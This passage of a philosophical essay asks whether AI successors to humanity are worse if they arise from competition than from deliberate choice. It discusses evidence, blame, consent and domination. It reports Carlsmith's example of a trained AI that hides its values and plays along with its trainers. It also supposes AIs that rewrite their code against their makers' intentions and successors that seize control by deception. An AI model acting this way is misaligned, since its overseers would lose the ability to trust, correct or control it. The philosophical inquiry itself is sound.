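Robin Hanson raises a problem that would remain even if everyone agreed on a successor. In The Trajectory's *A Successor Must be Adaptive*, he warns that humanity is losing the adaptive capacities that once made civilisations robust. He expects our world order to collapse and a more adaptive one to replace it unless we change course radically.

He attributes this to what he calls cultural drift. For most of history there were thousands of fairly separate cultures, and their customs changed slowly. A culture whose customs left it hungry or defenceless tended to disappear or copy its neighbours. Today a few very large cultures share many of the same values, while wealth and peace protect them from the consequences of their mistakes. Their customs also change much faster. In Lewontin's terms, there is less variation between cultures and less difference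 in how well they reproduce, so selection no longer removes harmful customs as quickly as new ones appear.

Hanson's main example is the birth rate. A population needs about 2.1 children per woman to replace itself. At 1.4, each generation is a third smaller than the one before, and after three generations 30% of the original number remain. The Amish, a Christian group that avoids much modern technology, number roughly 400,000 in North America and have been doubling about every twenty years. At that rate, they would outnumber the present population of the United States in about two centuries, though nobody chose them as successors to the modern world.

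Two centuries is a long time for any trend to continue, and the Amish might change as they ran out of farmland. Low birth rates would also matter less to an economy in which AIs did the work. But whatever happens to birth rates, a civilisation can adopt customs that its members like and that slowly destroy it. Artificial minds could do the same. They might neglect their power stations, or stop making new minds because they enjoyed their own company.

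If people chose a gentle, contemplative successor that could not defend or maintain itself, it would rule only until a competitor replaced it. Faggella's definition partly allows for this by including the ability to survive. However, the more weight people give to survival when choosing a successor, the more it will resemble the one that competition would have produced anyway.

A singleton could protect a less competitive successor from rivals, but not from its own bad habits. The choosers might do better to let communities of successors live in different ways and copy what works from each other, with firm limits on conquest. That would keep some of the variety and selection that Hanson thinks our own culture has lost. The choosers would also have to accept that their successors would change in unplanned ways.

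### How a chosen future could be empty

A successor could last forever and still be a mistake, most simply because it was chosen by the wrong criteria. Complexity, which people who admire the richness of life sometimes propose maximising, can be such a criterion. One standard measure, Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest computer program that can produce a given pattern. A page of random letters scores higher than a page of Shakespeare because it has almost no regularities that a program can exploit. A successor that maximised complexity in this sense would fill the universe with noise.

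More ordinary criteria carry similar risks. A government that chose its successor for intelligence and hard work might bring about Bostrom's second scenario without any competition, because nobody had included play or rest among the criteria.

Almost everyone would put consciousness on the list, but nobody knows how to test for it. *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms and that computation may not be enough to produce it. On this view, AI is unlikely to become conscious on its current path, though this becomes more plausible as AI gets more like a brain or a living thing. Global workspace theory suggests that AI could be conscious, because it ties consciousness to sharing information among many processes, which a computer could do. Two careful, well-informed groups could therefore examine the same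 AI and disagree about whether it was conscious.

Even a fairly good test for consciousness might not help much. Suppose one in ten designs is conscious, and the test is right 90% of the time for conscious and unconscious designs alike. Out of 1,000 designs, 90 of the 100 conscious ones would pass, and so would 90 of the 900 unconscious ones, so a design that passed would have only a 50% chance of being conscious. In practice the problem is worse, because nobody could measure the test's accuracy without already knowing which designs were conscious. Developers who kept adjusting their designs until they passed would also produce more that merely looked conscious.

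People could thus choose a successor calmly, unanimously and with the best intentions, and leave a universe in which nobody felt anything. It would have as little consciousness as Bostrom's economy of modules. It might have less, because competition could leave some conscious minds in places nobody had bothered to take, whereas a successful plan would put the same design everywhere.

The choosers could reduce the risk by creating several kinds of successor. If each of four designs had an independent 50% chance of being conscious, the chance that none was would be about 6%. But if computation alone can't produce consciousness, four different computer programs would all lack it. The surest protection against this would be to leave a large share of the future to humans, whose consciousness is not in doubt. Shiller's small communities would preserve the species, but nearly everything else would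 still be lost if the successors weren't conscious.

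## Whether the route matters morally

To find out whether the route matters in itself, we have to compare two routes that lead to the same outcome, because a carefully chosen successor could still be a disaster and a race that nobody wanted could by luck produce something wonderful.

Imagine two worlds that are identical from the year 3000 onwards. In both, ten trillion artificial minds make all the important decisions, and a few million humans live comfortably among them. In the first, the raced world, these minds won a long competition between companies and countries that nobody had wanted and nobody managed to stop. In the second, the chosen world, humans picked these minds after decades of discussion and handed over control.

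The minds' memories must match too, because if one population felt proud of its origin and the other guilty, their lives would differ. So suppose that a fire destroyed the archives in both worlds and nobody remembers what happened. Suppose also that the humans who lived through the change had equally long and pleasant lives in both.

These assumptions remove most of the ordinary reasons for preferring choice to competition. People usually want to choose because they expect better successors, less suffering along the way or a more stable result, but here both routes have the same effects.

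### Judging a world by what it contains

On one view the two worlds are equally good, because the value of a future depends only on what is in it. An unplanned child's life is worth as much as a planned child's. Carlsmith gives the example of malaria, which is equally bad for a child whether it arose naturally or through someone's injustice. Consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, often conclude that the cause is irrelevant. Carlsmith notes that the cause often matters a great deal on richer ethical views.

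The philosopher Robert Nozick gave the best-known defence of the view that how a situation came about matters morally in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), a book about who should own what. An end-state principle judges a distribution of property by who has how much at a given moment. A historical principle also asks how they came to have it. Two villages might have identical houses and equally rich families, but the families in the first built or bought their homes, while half of those in the second drove out the previous owners. An end-state principle would judge the two villages alike, even though half the families in the second live in stolen houses.

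Nozick thought people were entitled to what they had acquired fairly or received freely from someone else who was entitled to it. If they got it by force or fraud, someone should put that right. The same could apply to control over the future. If the successors in the raced world took control by deceiving people, the remaining humans may have a claim against them. In that case, those successors are failing to correct a wrong, even though both sets of successors behave identically after 3000. They have a good excuse, because the archives are gone.

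However, Nozick's theory gives no general reason to prefer choice to competition. In his most famous example, a million basketball fans each pay 25 cents extra to watch Wilt Chamberlain, who ends up $250,000 richer. Nobody chose the resulting inequality, but Nozick considered it just, since every payment was voluntary. By that standard, competition could be just if it consisted entirely of voluntary sales, and a choice could be unjust if a majority forced it on everyone else.

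Justice is also different from value. A man who secretly tampers with contraception wrongs his partner, but the resulting child's life is worth no less. Similarly, people could act wrongly in bringing about a world that is as good as any other.

History may sometimes affect value as well. Few people would swap their wedding ring for an exact copy. But the ring's history matters to the couple, whereas nobody in 3000 knows which world they live in. The best case for a difference in value therefore rests on earlier people. A dying woman wants her children to be safe, not merely to believe that they will be. If fulfilling the wishes of the dead counts for something, the chosen world has a small advantage, because earlier people there got the future they had asked for.

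### What an origin is evidence of

Anyone in 3000 can see how the successors live, but people deciding now whether to let succession go ahead have to rely partly on where a candidate came from. Winning a competition shows that a trait spreads, while a deliberate design choice shows something about what the designers wanted.

Suppose, for illustration, that only one in ten possible successors would live well, and that living well has no effect on which successor wins a competition. The winner then has a 10% chance of living well. Now suppose that four in five design teams want their successors to live well and succeed half the time, while the remaining teams do no better than chance. A designed successor then has a 42% chance of living well (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1). But if the well-meaning teams succeed only 15% of the time, that chance falls to 14%, and learning that a successor was designed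 should barely raise our confidence that it lives well.

It may be hard to tell how often designers succeed. In an interview with Patel, Carlsmith pointed out that training can make a model say almost anything its makers want to hear, so its statements reflect what training rewarded and may reveal little about what would guide its plans. He asked Patel to imagine waking up to find that Nazi children were training him to be a loyal Nazi butler. An adult in that position would understand the children's instructions perfectly, play along, and recognise an obviously fake chance to defect to the Allies.

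Patel objected that an AI starts out less capable than its trainers, so it is more like a toddler raised by Nazis, and such a child might well become a Nazi. Carlsmith agreed that much of the hope comes from being able to shape an AI's values at that early stage. The danger is that an AI may already have different values by the time it understands its situation.

If Patel is right, a designed origin is fairly good evidence of a successor's values. But his example also shows that those values can be bad, since they come from its makers. A successor designed by an army might worry us more than one that won a commercial race.

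Either way, origin matters as evidence only while we lack better evidence. A buyer who has had a house thoroughly surveyed has little use for the builder's reputation. In the two worlds, everyone already knows how the successors live, so their origin adds no evidence.

### Whom to blame for a race

If the successors had turned out cruel, their victims in the raced world might have found nobody to hold responsible, whereas in the chosen world they could have named the people who picked the successors. Suppose ten companies built the AIs that took over, and any six would have been enough. Each company can truthfully say that its own withdrawal would have changed nothing.

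But the ten companies together did bring it about. If they could have agreed to stop and never tried, they share the blame. Nobody is to blame for the end of foraging, because Stone Age farmers had no way to reach such an agreement, but modern companies and governments can at least talk to one another.

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas makes a related point in *The Debate on the Ethical Self-Understanding of the Species*, part of a book about genetic engineering. Once people can intervene in their own evolution, he argues, they are responsible for its course, including the effects of what they fail to do. Carlsmith likewise sees no privileged default, because people who refuse to influence the values of the future leave those values to chance, selection and whoever is still trying to influence them.

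Some difference in blame remains. We usually blame a person who does harm more than one who fails to prevent it, and we don't blame someone who tried to prevent it and failed. Competitive pressure can also be an excuse, though often a weak one. We don't blame a man for handing his wallet to an armed robber, but we do blame a bank manager who gambles with depositors' money because a rival bank is doing it. A government that handed its police and courts to AI in order to keep up with its neighbours would be more like the bank manager.

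All this concerns the people who brought the successors about. The successors' lives are worth the same whether or not anyone can be identified as responsible for their existence. If the result is good, its designers deserve credit that nobody in a competitive race can claim, but that credit doesn't make the result better.

### Agreeing to be replaced

The route may matter morally because of consent. A surgeon and an attacker may make the same cut, but only the surgeon's patient has agreed to it. Likewise, if every human in the chosen world freely agreed to give up control, none of them has a complaint. Nobody in the raced world agreed, so people there may have been wronged even though their lives went equally well.

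Hardly any real choice would have everyone's agreement, and even a unanimous vote would not be enough if the handover were slow. If it took a hundred years, almost everyone alive at the end would have been born after the vote, and would have agreed to the handover no more than if it had come about through competition. Repeating the vote every twenty years would help, as long as each generation could still stop the handover, but the last vote would still bind everyone who came later.

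Agreement also means little without a decent alternative. If a country has handed control to its AIs and is about to overwhelm its neighbours, the neighbours' citizens might vote unanimously to hand over control too, but competition would have determined their choice.

The difference in consent is therefore much clearer between a race and an ideal choice than between a race and the choices people are likely to make. Requiring consent also protects only the people being replaced, because nobody can ask a mind before it exists whether it wants to exist or what it would like to value. This is true of both routes, but some philosophers think it matters more when somebody has made those decisions for the mind.

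### Rule by the designers

Evidence, responsibility and consent mostly favour choosing. Domination counts against it, because a competition has no ruler and a designer may be one.

C. S. Lewis argued in *The Abolition of Man* (1943) that what we call humanity's power over nature is really the power of some people over others. The owners of aeroplanes, for example, can refuse to carry other people, or can bomb them. People who use contraception to select which children are born have power over those children.

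Lewis then imagined a generation that could make its descendants exactly as it liked. Later generations might have wonderful machines, but they would be weaker, because their ancestors would already have determined how they used those machines. Even within the powerful generation, a few hundred planners, whom Lewis called the Conditioners, would make the decisions and rule billions of people not yet born.

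Lewis thought parents and teachers had always tried to shape children by passing on moral standards that bound the adults too, much as old birds teach young ones to fly. The Conditioners would instead manufacture moral standards, as a farmer raises poultry for purposes the birds know nothing about. Duty could not guide them, because they would also be deciding whether people should keep a sense of duty. They would have only their own impulses to follow, which come from heredity, digestion and the weather. Once humanity had completely conquered nature, it would therefore be subject to natural forces acting through the Conditioners' moods.

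If Lewis is right about this last step, successors that people design are barely more chosen than successors that competition produces. Accidents decide the outcome in both cases, though with design they happen in the minds of a few people.

In *On the Abolition of Man* (2024), Carlsmith replies that the Conditioners can use the values they already have. They can refuse to create people who love cruelty because they hate cruelty themselves. Lewis would object that a value can't be used to decide whether to keep that same value. But a feeling can still give someone a reason to act even if they could change it. A father who could take a pill to stop loving his children would still have a good reason not to take it, because he loves them.

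Carlsmith also denies that the Conditioners' descendants must be slaves. He argues that a maker does not reduce the freedom of the person it makes. If you learned that a powerful being had created you because it foresaw that you would pursue the goals you now have, you could still quit your job or join the circus, exactly as you could before you knew, because your brain, body and circumstances would be the same.

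The successors have the same abilities and options in both worlds, so if freedom depends on those things, they are equally free. But in the chosen world, somebody decided what they would be like. Carlsmith accepts that relations such as oppression require an agent on each side, so blind selection cannot oppress anyone.

He also accepts that designers can be tyrants even when nobody they create objects. His example is a dictator who fills the future with happy copies of himself, all glad to exist and deeply loyal to his regime. If this is still tyranny, then being happy with one's values doesn't show that the person who chose them did nothing wrong. It seems to matter that the dictator made these minds to serve himself. Makers who wanted their successors to live good lives and go their own way would be less open to the charge of tyranny.

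### Minds that cannot answer back

Habermas objects from the point of view of the person who has been designed. Parents who want their daughter to be a musician can send her to lessons, but she can argue, refuse, or work out years later what the lessons did to her. If they chose her genes for the same purpose, she can't argue with the choice or refuse it, because it was complete before she could speak, and she can't undo it later.

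Habermas also thinks genetic design would damage equality. He holds that people can treat one another as equals only if nobody depends irreversibly on anyone else. Children outgrow their dependence on their parents, but a designed person could never change places with the designer. Habermas makes an exception for design that prevents extreme evils practically everyone would want to avoid, because the designer can reasonably assume that the future person would agree.

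A common reply to Habermas is that genes don't fix the course of a life. Wienmeister (2022), in *Rereading Habermas in Times of CRISPR-cas*, argues that this reply mistakes a point about how people understand themselves for one about means and ends. Habermas says his worry requires only that a young person finds out that someone else planned her traits, not that genes determine everything. He also wonders whether people might get used to this, as they got used to Copernicus and Darwin.

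Habermas's argument changes when the designed person is an AI. He contrasts what has grown with what someone has made, but an artificial mind never had a natural version for its makers to replace. The makers also have to give it some aims, because a mind without any would not do anything, so they cannot just remove extreme evils and leave the rest alone.

Unlike the designed child Habermas describes, an AI might also be able to reject its makers' intentions by rewriting its own code, or even redesign its makers if it became far more capable than they are. Its dependence on them would be irreversible only if they had deliberately prevented such changes. People who wanted their choice to last would do this, for example by building AIs whose goals could never change.

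Habermas's objection is much stronger against a permanent choice than against design in general. A successor that could reconsider its values would be less dominated by its makers, but they would have less assurance that the future would stay as they intended, so they can't fully have both freedom for their successors and a guarantee of the result.

Successors in the two worlds are equally able to rewrite themselves, if they can at all. If they can't, those in the raced world are as stuck as those in the chosen world, but nobody trapped them on purpose. Domination could therefore make the designers' act wrong without making the chosen world a worse place to live.

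### Losing one's own kind

Some people think both worlds are bad, however good the successors' lives are. The AI researcher Nina Panickssery takes this position in *Why I am not a successionist*. She agrees that a theory of value in which only biological humans counted would be hard to justify. She objects because she prefers her own kind. She would not kill or sterilise her family so that smarter, kinder and happier people could take their place, and she feels the same about humanity.

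On this view, replacement is an equal loss by either route, but Panickssery judges the acts differently. She thinks it would be worth trying to build a worthy successor if human extinction were almost certain. She rejects the idea that people who could avoid extinction should choose it. A mother who gives her child away for a better one loses a child, as does a mother whose child dies in an accident, but the first mother also betrays her child.

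The route matters to Panickssery too. She could accept very gradual change in which each generation came from the last and endorsed the next, as she thinks happened when humans evolved from apes. She contrasts this with a scenario in which chimps raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become intelligent and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimps and take over the planet. Natural selection drove the change she accepts, so she is distinguishing descent from replacement rather than competition from choice. Her idea of descent is narrower than Hanson's, since he counts AIs as descendants.

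One commenter replied that a preference is not justified just because it is innate, since he has an innate urge to hurt people who oppose him and works hard to suppress it. Another answered that loving one's family need not interfere with anything else one values. That is usually true, but such love could interfere with other values if a future full of humans left no room for conscious AIs.

A commenter on *Alignment and succession the ideology of successionism* feels no more attachment to humans ten thousand years from now than to an artificial civilisation. Panickssery expects most people to share her preference for humans, but nothing in her argument would persuade this commenter. Another commenter asked why AIs should not favour their own kind as well. Partiality gives humans a reason to resist replacement, but it doesn't give AIs a reason not to replace them.

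Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, turns a partial view into a formula. An outcome's value to a person or community is

S = sum of (c × w)

where *w* is the well-being of each being and *c* is its connectedness, the share it carries of that person's or community's distinctive pattern of memories, values and relationships. Beings that carry the same piece of the pattern divide the credit for it, so adding more copies doesn't raise the total.

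Shiller's argument looks different in these terms. In the earlier illustration, 10 billion humans have a well-being of 5 each and 40 billion artificial minds have a well-being of 8 each. If the humans together carry the whole pattern of human civilisation, S is 5. If the artificial minds carry only half of it, S is 4, so replacement is a loss even though total well-being is more than six times as high. Replacement is a gain only if the artificial minds carry more than 62.5% of the pattern.

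The formula is troubling because it would let a slaveholding society count its slaveholders' customs as part of the pattern. But it separates how much of humanity survives in its successors from how those successors came about, two things people often confuse. The score depends only on the first, so two worlds with identical successors get the same score.

### Three mixed cases

Real routes to succession would probably combine competition and choice. The table shows what becomes of the four proposed differences in three such cases.

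| | Evidence | Responsibility | Consent | Domination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Competition set up on purpose** | What the rules rewarded | Falls on the organisers | People can agree to the rules | Limited, because the organisers leave many traits open |
| **Breeding** | What the breeders could measure | Falls on the breeders, less so for side effects | Depends on who authorised them | Strong for the traits they selected |
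| **Many firms, no overall plan** | What each firm wanted, and what sold | Clear for each product, shared for the total | To products only | Over each product, but not over the future as a whole |

Suppose a world assembly lets a thousand kinds of AI compete for fifty years in a sealed environment. The rules reward honesty and penalise harm, and the winner will take control of the future. Assadi would count the result as chosen, and it resembles choice in most of the ways that matter morally. The assembly would be responsible for a bad winner, just as someone who lights a fire in a dry forest is responsible when the wind spreads it. People can also agree to the contest without knowing who will win, as they do with elections.

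The assembly has less control over the winner than a designer would, so the charge of domination is weaker. But the contest might create a new wrong, because the 999 losing kinds of AI, if they were conscious, would have lived and died for the sake of a selection procedure. An open race or a single careful design could avoid this.

Lewis and Habermas disagree about breeding. Lewis lists selective breeding among the ways one generation rules the next. Habermas groups the traditional breeder with the farmer and the doctor, because all three have to work with the natural tendencies of living things, and contrasts them with the genetic engineer.

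Habermas's contrast seems to make little difference to the minds that result. Suppose one team tests a million random variants and keeps the best, while another writes exactly the same mind directly. Both teams wanted the same thing and got it, so it is hard to see why only the second team's mind should have a complaint.

Whether a trait was chosen or is a side effect makes more difference. Breeders who selected a mind for obedience have decided that it will be obedient. If it also turns out to be anxious, because the two traits happen to go together, the breeders may have been careless, but they did not impose anxiety on it for their own purposes. One mind can therefore have both chosen and unchosen traits, and the complaint about domination applies only to the chosen ones.

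In the last case, hundreds of companies each design AIs for their customers, and sixty years later AIs run the world, an outcome nobody designed. Habermas expected something similar in genetics. He thought that in a liberal society, markets would leave genetic decisions to individual parents and the whims of consumers.

Customers in this case agree to buy assistants, tutors and managers, but they never agree to succession. Robin Hanson would reply that most great changes happen this way. In an article quoted in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, he argues that many small choices tend to push in the same direction, and within a few decades they can add up to changes that are extremely hard to reverse. Preventing such changes for centuries would take much stronger and more intrusive coordination than preventing a nuclear war or a pandemic.

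Hanson's point is a serious problem for anyone who thinks a change is wrong whenever nobody agreed to its total effect. Nobody agreed to the total effect of cars on cities either. But people who dislike that effect can still restrict cars, and many cities have. Once humans have lost control of the future, they can't correct that change or any later one. It is reasonable to demand more agreement for a change that ends people's power to object than for one that leaves it intact.

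This case also combines two complaints that arise separately in the pure cases. The AIs can object that companies shaped them for profit, as Lewis's descendants object to the Conditioners. The humans can object that nobody asked them, as people can after a race. If the AIs had excellent lives, the future would be as valuable as an identical one with a better history, but both complaints would still be valid.

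Governments could address part of the humans' complaint by holding a vote on the products' combined effect before control passed to the AIs, even if every product stayed the same. A vote would do less for the AIs. Habermas concluded that democratic approval could not restore equality between designers and the people they design.
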